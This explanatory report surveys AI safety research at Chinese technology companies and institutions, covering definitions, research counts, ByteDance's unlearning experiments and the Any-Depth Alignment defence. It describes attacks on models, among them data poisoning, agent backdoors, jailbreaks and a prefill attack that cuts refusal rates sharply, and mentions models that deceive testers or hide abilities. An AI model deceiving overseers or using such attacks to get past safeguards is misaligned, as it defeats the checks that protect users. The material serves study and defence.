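# AI safety research at Chinese technology companies

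## What is meant by AI safety in China, and who studies it?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how their makers can prevent it. Much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which learn to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. A growing part concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Chinese technology companies build both, and some of them publish research on making them safe, alone or with universities. How much of their work counts as safety research depends a good deal on how safety is defined, and its meaning is more open in Chinese than in English.

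### The meaning of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Researchers writing in English usually distinguish the two. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) defined AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as protection of the systems themselves against attack. The Chinese term for the field, 人工智能安全, covers both, and Concordia AI translates it as "AI safety/security" when the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

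Official usage of *anquan* is broader still. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) cites the China scholar Matt Sheehan, who says the Communist Party's phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology. That meaning partly survives. The standards committee TC260 issued a guide to AI risks and how to manage them in September 2026, and the committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists so many *anquan* risks that engineers working on very different problems can all accurately say they work on *anquan*. The risks include chatbots that give out illegal information, training data that attackers have tampered with, models that deceive their testers or hide their real abilities, and foreign governments that cut off China's supply of chips.

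For research purposes it helps to separate content safety, attacks on AI systems, and frontier AI safety.

Content safety means keeping a model's output within the law and the state's content rules, including political ones. A chatbot that answers a forbidden political question has failed at content safety even if its answer is accurate. In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Sample test questions for the industry treat that subject as a threat to national unity. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's cultural work. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, along with government-sponsored ones. Colville was making a political point against analysts who see Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety converging. But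 content safety also covers output that regulators elsewhere worry about, such as violent or discriminatory material.

Attacks on AI systems fall under "security" in English. The standard example is data poisoning, in which someone alters a model's training data so that the model gives wrong or harmful answers. TC260 also applies the idea to tampering with the documents, web pages or stored memories that a model consults after release. In a related method, an attacker plants a backdoor in a model, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen signal appears. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI, part of the technology group Tencent, had substantial success planting backdoors in agents that shop online or use software tools.

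Frontier AI safety deals with severe risks from the most capable models. The usual example is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Other risks are help with cyberattacks, deception, and loss of human control. One way to study these risks is to give a model dangerous requests and count how often it complies. SALAD-Bench, a test set from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. Much of the work to reduce these risks is called alignment. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2026 that the core of alignment is keeping a model's behaviour consistent with human intentions and safety constraints, according to Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026). The risks it wanted to prevent included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

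These categories overlap. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules, is an attack on the system, but the attacker may want instructions for making a weapon or a banned political text. Even so, Chinese institutions use much the same categories. In February 2026 CAICT, a state think tank, published a new version of its safety tests with separate headings for content safety, adversarial safety (resistance to attacks) and frontier safety. Concordia AI noted in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the frontier heading was new and that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the enlarged list.

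Content safety has had detailed requirements for longer. Elmgren and Guest found that TC260's technical guidance of February 2024 set specific tests for bias, privacy violations and political content, but only encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception. The first draft of the national standard that followed omitted these long-term risks.

### Who does the research

Most of the research discussed here comes from large technology groups, model start-ups, universities and state-backed laboratories.

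| Kind of organisation | Name | What it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology group | ByteDance | TikTok, its Chinese sister app Douyin, the Doubao chatbot and the Seed models |
| | Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud computing and the Qwen models |
| | Tencent | The messaging app WeChat, games and the Hunyuan models |
| | Ant Group | The payment app Alipay and the Ling models |
| | Baidu | A search engine and the Ernie models |
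| | Huawei | Telecoms equipment, phones, AI chips and the Pangu models |
| Model start-up | Zhipu (Z.ai) | The GLM models |
| | DeepSeek | The DeepSeek models, including R1 |
| | Moonshot AI | The Kimi models and chatbot |
| | MiniMax | Text, speech and video models |
| University | Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong | Papers on alignment, attacks and safety tests |
| State-backed laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Models, the OpenCompass testing platform and SALAD-Bench |
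| | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Large models and the FlagEval testing platform |
| | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Computing power for research and model training |

The large groups had to prevent misuse of their other products long before they had language models, and their safety staff may work on fraud, data protection or social media posts as well as on AI. A start-up's main product is the model. Several start-ups and some of the large groups release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A safeguard that runs only on the company's own servers does not apply when someone runs the model elsewhere.

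Government money and influence reach all four kinds. The city of Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund BAAI. Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. Elmgren and Guest note that safety is not its stated focus, though it has published a good deal on the subject. They describe Peng Cheng Laboratory as closely linked to the military. Chinese universities and companies also tend to have closer ties to the state than their counterparts abroad. These ties do not make a laboratory's findings wrong, but they do mean that it may be testing the models of an industry it is meant to help.

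A research group's nationality can also be hard to assign. *The State of AI Safety in China* includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, among the main research groups in China. Concordia AI left ByteDance's group off its map of research groups by city because the researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States.

### The bodies that test, set standards and report

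Much of what outsiders know about Chinese companies' safety work comes from five other organizations, each with its own reasons for describing that work as it does.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has tested AI products since 2018. Companies sign up for its tests and receive certificates. Elmgren and Guest think commercial motives explain much of the interest, since a firm can show customers a good score. In July 2025 CAICT assessed the safety of 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. Jeffrey Ding, who describes the exercise in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), found the tests intriguing but noted that CAICT anonymises most of its results. The ministry has little reason to embarrass companies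 in an industry it is trying to develop, and anonymity probably makes firms more willing to take part.

CAICT manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium of companies and academic institutions that works under the same ministry's guidance. The alliance brings firms into CAICT's tests and collects their voluntary safety commitments. Its account of the industry comes largely from the industry itself.

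The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) belongs to China's national standards body and writes the main technical standards on AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI and censors the internet, oversaw TC260's 2026 framework. Research institutes and companies helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC's oversight gives TC260 a political interest in content control. TC260 also has an economic interest, since its framework treats promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

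Companies contribute to the standards they must later meet. Colville found that ten of the 17 firms that had signed the alliance's safety pledge contributed to a 2025 standard for generative AI. Researchers and testers also sit on the committee. When TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, it chose Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, as chair, and one of the vice-chairs came from CAICT. Praise from one of these institutions for another is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

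The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, BAAI and CAICT, that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. It debuted in Paris in February 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) could find no staff, research teams or budget belonging to CnAISDA itself. They also could not establish its exact relationship with the government, though its leaders said it had government support. Its members include scientists who have warned about catastrophic risks for years, and as China's representative it has an interest in showing foreign audiences that China takes those risks seriously. Its Chinese name, unlike the English one, puts "development" before "safety".

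Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies and promotes AI safety, is the source of many of the figures on the field. It publishes a newsletter and regular surveys, and since 2025 it has also tested models itself. In July 2026 it launched the second version of its risk-monitoring platform, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. No ministry runs it, but it works with the people it reports on. It has joined CAICT in collecting examples of good practice from companies, and it hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It also wants China and the West to cooperate on AI safety, which gives it some reason to notice signs of progress. But it does publish its survey methods, and the 2024 edition lists its exclusions: the security of data and of model weights, military weapons, and safety papers on smaller models.

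### Research and compliance

Companies often present several kinds of work together as "safety". The kind of research that is useful for comparing companies produces a published method, test or finding that other people can examine, such as the backdoor experiments on shopping agents or SALAD-Bench.

Companies do compliance work to get permission to operate, since they must generally file with the CAC before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. According to Nick Corvino's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* (ChinaTalk, 2026), a company prepares a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a large bank of test questions, to show that its model refuses what it should and still answers ordinary requests. Corvino posed as a student founder and found online vendors who would write the paperwork for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to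 $11,000). One promised to finish it in 15 working days. Such work can take skill and may well make a product less harmful, but it doesn't add to what other researchers know.

Product moderation is the daily screening of what users ask and what a model answers. It may rest on serious research, for example when a company trains a separate "guardrail" model to check another model's inputs and outputs. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does unless the company publishes the method or the error rates. Companies also sell moderation. Baidu, ByteDance and the games company NetEase market AI safety services, often by extending older cybersecurity products.

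Policy reports and white papers describe risks and make recommendations, usually without new experiments, and some of them are close to advertising. BotSmart, a firm that sells compliance services, predicted in a white paper that China's AI safety market would grow from 89 billion yuan in 2024 to 242 billion in 2028. Corvino thought these numbers were inflated.

Work on either frontier safety or content safety can be research or compliance. When CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. That is a research finding, even though it concerns content control. A company could also fill in a form about biological weapons, a frontier safety subject, and learn nothing from it. Some tests cover both subjects under one heading. The "safety and values" category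 on BAAI's FlagEval platform checks whether a model will assist with cyberattacks and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, so a high score could reflect either kind of caution.

Department names are no more reliable a guide. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) relays reports that ByteDance set up a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026, alongside its model-building team, Seed. Two months later, Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) described plans for a department within Seed for alignment and "preparedness", calling it the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. How much research each department does will be clear only from the work it publishes.

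Companies therefore appear to play a larger or smaller part in AI safety depending on which of these activities one counts. In its 2024 survey, Concordia AI identified the main research groups by their papers on frontier AI safety and found them mostly in universities, with a few in companies and state-backed laboratories. Companies are far more prominent in the CAC's register, which has more than 6,000 entries, including 67 for Alibaba alone.

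## How has company participation grown, and how large is it?

By Concordia AI's count, the number of company laboratories among China's leading frontier safety research groups rose from two to five during 2024. The number of university groups grew at about the same rate, so companies ran about one in five leading groups both before and after the increase. China's total output of frontier safety papers has grown several times over since 2023. Companies' share of that output depends on how one counts papers they write with universities and which laboratories one considers Chinese.

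### Company work before 2023

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces the earliest Chinese worries about advanced AI to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Research institutions soon began related technical work. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *China-related AI safety and governance paths* mentions a Tsinghua University centre that opened in 2019 to study robust and explainable AI, meaning systems that cope with unusual or hostile inputs and make decisions people can understand. BAAI was advertising for researchers in similar areas. By 2022 the National Natural Science Foundation of China was inviting proposals on data poisoning, backdoors and related attacks.

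Companies came to AI safety partly through ethics. From 2018 onward, a number of Chinese laboratories published principles for developing AI, but most were too general to address the most capable models. Some companies also set up ethics committees. Alibaba announced one in September 2022, with outside experts as advisers. Companies said little about how these committees worked, so their effect is hard to judge. As late as 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* called companies' internal ethics and governance practices largely a black box.

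A second kind of document was meant to turn ethical principles into engineering goals. In July 2021 CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research institute of the online retailer JD.com, published a *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It described trustworthy AI in terms of qualities such as reliability, transparency and data protection. The white paper is a policy document with no original experiments, but it shows that a company was helping to define the field before chatbots made the subject urgent.

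Companies were also doing technical research by then, much of it on systems that interpret images. Some of this research dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, so that a model misreads them. In March 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. The researchers put a few small stickers on a road, and the car's driver-assistance system mistook them for a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane.

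Other research addressed deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. Most face-swapping programs paste an altered face into an existing picture, leaving a faint boundary where the two images meet. In *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2020), researchers from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia trained a model to find that boundary rather than the quirks of any particular forgery program, so it could also detect fakes from programs it wasn't trained on.

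This earlier work was safety research, although none of it was about language models that deceive their users or help people build weapons. Some of the skills carried over, since a jailbreak is also an input designed to make a model misbehave. Companies therefore already had relevant experience by 2023, the year in which the best-known counts of their work begin.

### China's share of world research, 2018 to 2023

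For *Still a drop in the bucket*, analysts at the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety-related articles from a very large collection of academic publications. They found about 45,000 articles released between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

ETO found that authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 12% of the safety articles, compared with 30% for American organisations and 18% for European ones. This placed China second among individual countries, but its researchers were less prominent in safety than in AI research generally. Among the most-cited tenth of articles from each year, the Chinese share was 18%, the American 44% and the European 17%.

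These percentages are estimates. ETO used a very broad definition of safety, and its model sometimes picked the wrong articles. ETO included only articles with English titles and abstracts, which leaves out anything published only in Chinese. Some articles also lacked information about where their authors worked. The percentages can overlap because an article by a Chinese and an American author counts towards both countries.

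The data end in 2023 and mostly combine companies with universities, but ETO's ranking of institutions gives one indication of where Chinese companies stood. None was among the ten institutions that produced the most safety articles worldwide. Google ranked first, and Carnegie Mellon and Stanford were also in the top three. Tsinghua University, in fifth place, was the only institution in the top ten that was not American.

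### Growth in papers since 2023

Concordia AI counts a much narrower body of work. Its dataset starts in April 2023 and includes only papers on frontier models, which in practice means large models and AI models for scientific research. Chinese authors must also have contributed substantially to each paper.

The two definitions give very different totals. ETO's 12% amounts to around 5,400 articles over six years, or 75 a month, while Concordia AI found about seven a month for 2023. A test with stickers on a road would fit ETO's definition but not Concordia AI's, even if someone ran it today. The low starting point in Concordia AI's data reflects both a new subject and new interest in safety.

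Output on that new subject rose quickly. In its May 2024 report, Concordia AI found an average of about six papers a month over seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six, or roughly 130 papers in all. After updating the database to mid-December 2024, it put the average at about seven a month for 2023 and 18 a month for 2024.

Monthly output held steady through 2024 and then rose. Concordia AI had thought that interest might have levelled off after the rush that followed ChatGPT. The 2026 edition of its report, released in July, put output at around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The April figure is about three times the 2024 average, but monthly output can jump around conference deadlines, so the trend is more reliable than the exact multiple.

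These totals include universities, companies and state-backed laboratories. They show how much the field grew without showing who was responsible.

### Growth in company research groups

To see who leads the research, Concordia AI looks at the last two or three names on every paper in its dataset, because machine learning papers usually list senior researchers last. It calls these people anchor authors and assumes they probably guided the work. It counts a research group as "key" if at least one of its members was an anchor author on at least three frontier safety papers.

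The first list, from October 2023, had 13 groups. The May 2024 list had 11, even though output had more than doubled. The main reason was a stricter rule that required a group to have three frontier safety papers within about a year. Concordia AI dropped five groups that had too few relevant publications, merged two Tsinghua groups because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant work at both, and added four new ones. The fall from 13 to 11 is therefore not evidence of declining interest, and Concordia AI itself saw more groups taking up the subject.

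Two of the 11 groups, ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia, belonged to companies. ByteDance's team was one of the four additions. Microsoft's lab was already on the 2023 list.

| Date of count | Key groups | Groups at companies | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| December 2024 | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| July 2026 | 28 | No figure; 8 at most | 29% at most |

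The number of company groups grew two and a half times between May and December 2024, but the total grew almost as fast, mostly through university laboratories, so the companies' share rose only from 18% to 21%. That difference means very little, because with totals this small, one laboratory more or less would change the share by several percentage points.

Some of the increase may come from the longer period the database covered, which was about 13 months in May 2024 and 20 months in December. If Concordia AI counted papers over the whole period, a company researcher who guided one frontier safety paper every six months would have had two papers by the first date and three by the second, enough to make her group "key" with no change in her pace of work. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus, and both explanations could be true.

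EconoTimes reports that 20 of the 28 key groups in 2026 were at universities but gives no figure for companies, which can account for at most the other eight. One of those eight is very probably the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was a key group in 2024 and co-authored about one in ten of the papers in the 2026 report. That would leave companies with at most seven groups, a quarter of the total, and possibly fewer than the five they had in 2024.

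The list of groups has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. The established groups may now write more, and Concordia AI may have tightened its rule again. Many more researchers may also be publishing one or two safety papers without reaching the threshold. A company whose engineers occasionally publish on safety adds to the number of papers but never appears on the list.

Counts of papers and groups also don't measure quality. Concordia AI tried to assess it in 2024 by checking whether each group's anchor authors had been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference or ranked among the top 2% of scientists in their field by citations. Eight of the 11 groups, including both company groups, had an anchor author who met at least one of these criteria. Concordia AI acknowledged that such honours are an incomplete measure and slow to reflect change. They are also based on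 past work, which may have had nothing to do with safety.

### How the counting rule changes the company share

In a hypothetical country, researchers publish ten safety papers in a year. Two have only company authors, four have only academic authors, and four are joint papers. Each joint paper has four authors, including one who works for a company, and the last author is a professor.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Company share |
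|---|---|---|
| Any author from a company | 2 + 4 = 6 of 10 papers | 60% |
| Last author from a company | 2 of 10 papers | 20% |
| Fraction of authors from companies | 2 + (4 × ¼) = 3 of 10 papers | 30% |

All three answers are correct, but they suit different purposes. The 60% figure shows how often companies take part in safety research, and the 20% figure is a rough guide to how often they lead it. Counting fractions of authors comes closest to measuring how much of the work company employees do, though it assumes that everyone on a paper contributed equally, which is rarely true. None of the rules measures funding, so a company that pays for a professor's research and supplies the computers scores zero on all of them if none of its employees is an author.

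Under Concordia AI's rule for key groups, whether a company is listed could also depend on the order of authors' names. The two papers that the companies wrote alone are one short of the threshold. If the same company researcher worked on all four joint papers and was listed third of four authors each time, she would be an anchor author four times and her company would have a key group. The company would not make the list if she were named first on each paper, as junior researchers often are, because she would not then be an anchor author.

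Chinese companies and universities often publish papers together, and these could be described as company research, university research or both. Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI collaborated on research into backdoor attacks on shopping agents. Tsinghua researchers and RealAI, a Beijing AI company, tested how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V withstood manipulated images. In 2026, Tsinghua and Ant Group published a five-layer security framework for OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, according to AI Safety in China.

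The published figures also use different counting rules. ETO's national percentages include a paper if any author works in the country, and the figure of one paper in ten for Shanghai AI Laboratory likewise includes co-authored papers. Concordia AI's list of key groups is based on anchor authors. The laboratory's 10% of papers and the companies' 21% of groups are therefore not comparable, and they don't show that companies do twice as much as the laboratory.

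Counting papers by any affiliation would probably give companies their largest share, because they would get full credit for every joint paper. The anchor-author rule tends to favour universities, where professors put their names last on their students' work. A fair estimate of the companies' share would include at least these two figures.

### Which laboratories count as Chinese

Both company groups on the May 2024 list are hard to classify. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but the researchers whose work put it on the list worked in the United States.

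Microsoft Research Asia has worked in Beijing since the late 1990s and employs many Chinese scientists, but it belongs to an American company. A team there that studies AI's effects on society worked with the International Digital Economy Academy, a research institute in Shenzhen, on a variant of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to follow written principles. The researchers built a library of safety guidelines and combined guidelines from it with users' requests to a model. With the University of Science and Technology of China, the same team studied how people could misuse scientific AI, particularly in chemistry, and created a red-teaming test for such misuse.

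In May 2024, two company groups could be counted as Chinese: ByteDance, which is Chinese-owned, and Microsoft Research Asia, which did its work in China. Neither met both criteria, so the count falls to one if only ownership or only location is used, and to zero if both are required.

Counting research groups by owner rather than location better shows what Chinese technology companies choose to support, because the owner decides whether to fund and publish the research. By that count, Chinese companies ran one of the 11 leading groups in May 2024, or 9%. Location matters more for other questions, such as how many people in China have experience in safety research, because someone who trains at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing can later take those skills to Alibaba or a university.

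The December 2024 figure can't be adjusted in the same way because Concordia AI's review of the year refers to five private company laboratories without naming them. If Microsoft Research Asia was still one of the five, four were Chinese-owned, and the rise from one to four would be proportionally larger than the rise from two to five.

Multiplying China's share of papers by companies' share would also give a misleading estimate of Chinese companies' share, because a paper can count towards both without involving a Chinese company. The chemistry paper counts as Chinese under any rule that requires only one Chinese institution, because it has authors at Chinese universities, and it counts as a company paper because of Microsoft's involvement.

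### Company work that the counts leave out

Companies publish much of their safety work outside research papers. Alibaba and Tencent issued reports on frontier AI safety in the winter of 2023–24, and Tencent's had a full chapter on aligning large models with human values. Baidu's security team wrote an article on red-teaming in April 2024. A later Alibaba report covered its alignment measures, red-teaming and content screening tools, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. CAICT and Ant Group's test of DeepSeek's R1 produced a new result, but ChinAI found it in a think-tank report, which a search for papers would miss.

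Technical standards are another example. Ant Group employees were the main writers of an international standard for testing the security of large language models, which the World Digital Technology Academy released in April 2024. A test procedure that other companies can use may well do more for safety than another paper on jailbreaks, but it doesn't count toward a company's total in Concordia AI's dataset.

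Ant Group also shows how much publications and staffing can differ. Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president, said in December 2023 that nearly 20% of the technical staff working on the company's large models were working on ethics. Five months later, Ant Group was not among the key research groups. *The State of AI Safety in China* calls the claim difficult to verify, though it treats the company's work on the testing standard as partial support. "Ethics" could include compliance, moderation and data protection, so the claim could be true despite the missing papers, but the company also had an obvious interest in reporting a large number.

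Concordia AI also has a financial tie to the industry. In its 2024 report, it disclosed receiving consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said that none of this business was connected with the report. The risk of bias is probably smaller in a count of public papers than in a judgement about whether a company behaves responsibly, because other researchers can check the dataset.

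Safety results for specific models are even harder to find. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. Nine had such a result by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

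The companies may still have tested the 813 models privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. They averaged 95 releases each, so many of the models were probably close variants, and a developer might test one version and rely on the result for the rest. Companies must also test chatbots and image generators before registering them for public use, and regulators try the models too. Concordia AI counted 302 such systems registered by the end of 2024. However, much of this testing concerns content safety, and companies don't have to publish the results.

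## What safety research do the large technology groups do?

Of the six large technology groups, only ByteDance had a team on Concordia AI's May 2024 list of key frontier safety research groups. The other five also work on safety, but more of what they publish is screening tools, security tests, technical standards and policy reports.

### ByteDance's Responsible AI team

ByteDance's Responsible AI team did its best-known early work in San Jose, California, and published under the name of the company's general research arm, ByteDance Research. The team wrote about unlearning and about watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in generated text so that software can recognise it as machine-made. Two of the researchers, Yang Liu and Yuanshun Yao, also contributed to a 2023 survey on how to evaluate a language model's alignment. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed one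 of the team's unlearning papers among the best machine learning safety papers of 2023, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*.

By 2025 Seed, the laboratory that builds ByteDance's models, was doing some of this work. Xiaojun Xu, who had co-written the team's main unlearning paper, also co-wrote a Seed paper on how to stop a harmful answer partway through. In October 2026 ByteDance announced internally that the whole Responsible AI team would join a new department in Seed.

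### Unlearning harmful answers

Developers commonly make a chatbot safer through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people write or rank answers and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. Good answers are expensive to collect, but testers and users' complaints cheaply supply plenty of bad ones. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) examines how much a developer can achieve with bad answers alone.

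Their method reverses ordinary training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The training loss for a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a loss of about 6.9. Ordinary training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, which makes the training text more likely. Unlearning instead raises the loss on harmful answers, a procedure called gradient ascent.

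Used alone, gradient ascent wrecked the model. After about 1,000 small batches of examples, OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, answered harmful questions with gibberish, but many of its answers to ordinary questions were gibberish or plainly wrong too. Yao and colleagues therefore combined three losses. Each training step changes the parameters θ as follows:

θ(new) = θ(old) − ε₁∇L(forget) − ε₂∇L(random) − ε₃∇L(normal)

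The symbol ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises a loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers that loss. The three ε values set the weight of each loss.

- **L(forget)** is the ordinary loss on the harmful answers with a minus sign in front. Lowering it makes those answers less likely. The calculation covers the answer but not the question, which worked much better than including both.
- **L(random)** is the ordinary loss on answers taken from unrelated questions. It teaches the model to meet a harmful question with something irrelevant but grammatical, which helps it keep the ability to write coherent text.
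- **L(normal)** compares the new model with the original on ordinary questions. It uses the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the original model's probability for each possible next token and q is the new model's. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they drift apart.

The loss on harmful answers was a poor guide to when to stop training. In the trial with OPT-1.3B, the loss had passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model was still giving harmful answers. The ordinary examples also needed the same format as the harmful ones. Otherwise the model could learn a shortcut, such as writing nonsense whenever it saw the question-and-answer format, without forgetting anything about the subject.

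For the main test, Yao and colleagues took harmful questions and answers from a Peking University dataset and ordinary factual questions from the TruthfulQA dataset. They compared their method with the original models and with models trained further on ordinary books. The table shows the share of harmful answers the models gave to 200 harmful questions not used during unlearning.

| Model | Original | Further training on books | Unlearning without random answers | Unlearning with all three losses |
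|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 34.5% | 3% | 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 51.5% | 52.5% | 1% | 3% |

The low rates on unseen questions suggest that the models had lost a general tendency to give harmful answers, rather than just particular answers. However, blanks and gibberish counted as harmless, and with all three losses, Llama 2 responded to harmful questions mostly by repeating a single character. Yao and colleagues accepted this because a developer with only bad examples has no good answers to train the model on, and because they thought one harmful answer could lose a user's trust even after many good ones. Replacing the random answers with a stock refusal was an easy improvement. OPT-1.3B then gave harmful answers to 3% of the unseen questions and produced readable text.

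They then compared unlearning with full RLHF on OPT-1.3B. RLHF reduced the share of harmful answers to unseen questions to 7.5%. Unlearning did slightly better with only about 2% of RLHF's computing time. They describe this as better alignment performance, but that holds only if alignment means avoiding harmful output. RLHF also used good answers as training data and was meant to produce helpful replies. They judged harm with a moderation model whose makers had trained it on the same Peking University data, so the tests might have missed kinds of harm that the dataset lacks.

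The method worked on other unwanted output. Yao and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the first Harry Potter book and then had it unlearn the text, which cut the success rate of attempts to extract passages from 81% to 1%. The method also reduced false answers to misleading questions from 45.5% to 8.5%, but the models mostly stopped answering such questions rather than learning the facts.

The paper was among the first on unlearning in large language models, and later researchers have found problems with the whole approach. For example, Reisizadeh and colleagues, cited in *UnlearningSoup* (2026), found that unlearned models still leak what they were supposed to forget when they pick at random among several likely next tokens, as chatbots usually do. In the Harry Potter test the models always chose the most likely token, so a 1% leak rate could be much too low for a chatbot that thousands of people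 question repeatedly.

Unlearning can also fail after a model is released. Users often quantise a downloaded model, rounding its parameters to save memory, and the rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning made. *DUSK* (2025), a paper on how to unlearn one source without losing facts that other sources share, cites work on this failure. It also cites a position paper that describes current unlearning benchmarks as weak measures of progress. Unlearning can leave traces in a model's output, and the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a method for detecting them.

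These results suggest that the 2023 experiments, while not wrong, measured a model's answers to straightforward questions, and that the model may retain the underlying knowledge. That matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can sample from them, quantise them or train them further.

### Any-Depth Alignment

Seed's 2025 work started from a different weakness in safety training. A chat model receives a conversation as one string of text, with special markers showing whose turn it is. Safety training mostly teaches the model to refuse immediately after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, or not at all.

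Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, showed how easily an attacker can get past that point. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. A 25-token opening cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10% on several models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than a quarter of the time after a 100-token opening.

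Their remedy is to insert the assistant's marker again in the middle of the answer, as though a new reply were about to start. The model then often refuses to go on, even though it would have continued happily without the marker. In the simpler version, which Zhang and colleagues call rethinking, the software does the following:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, it makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the assistant's marker to the end.
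2. It lets the model write up to 20 more tokens in the copy.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, it shows the refusal to the user and stops the answer. If they don't, it throws the copy away and the answer continues.

The other version reads the model's internal state at the marker, without waiting for the model to write anything. At every token, a model computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state, h. A simple classifier, or linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant b, to get a score, w·h + b. If the score is too high, the software stops the answer.

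Zhang and colleagues trained probes on about 600,000 examples from harmful and harmless conversations. Probes applied at the inserted marker correctly classified more than 99.5% of new examples, while probes applied at the last ordinary token of the answer did consistently worse. The model's hidden state apparently carries information about harmfulness throughout the text, but shows it clearly only at the position where the model was trained to make a safety judgment.

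To test the method on long attacks, the researchers needed long harmful answers, which well-behaved models rarely write. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make a misaligned GPT model, which complied with every harmful request and wrote more than 3,500 tokens on average. They fed the openings of its answers to other models. With a 500-token opening, Google's Gemma 2 refused 0.4% of the requests in one standard set. Rethinking raised the refusal rate to 90.8%, and the probe raised it to 100%. On other models, the probe still worked almost perfectly with openings of 2,500 tokens.

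Asking Gemma 2 whether its previous response was harmful also needs no extra training, and it caught more of the same attacks than rethinking did (99.2%). The probe's advantage is clearest in false alarms. Asking the question wrongly flagged 20.6% of harmless requests written to sound dangerous, compared with 6.2% for rethinking and 0.4% for the probe.

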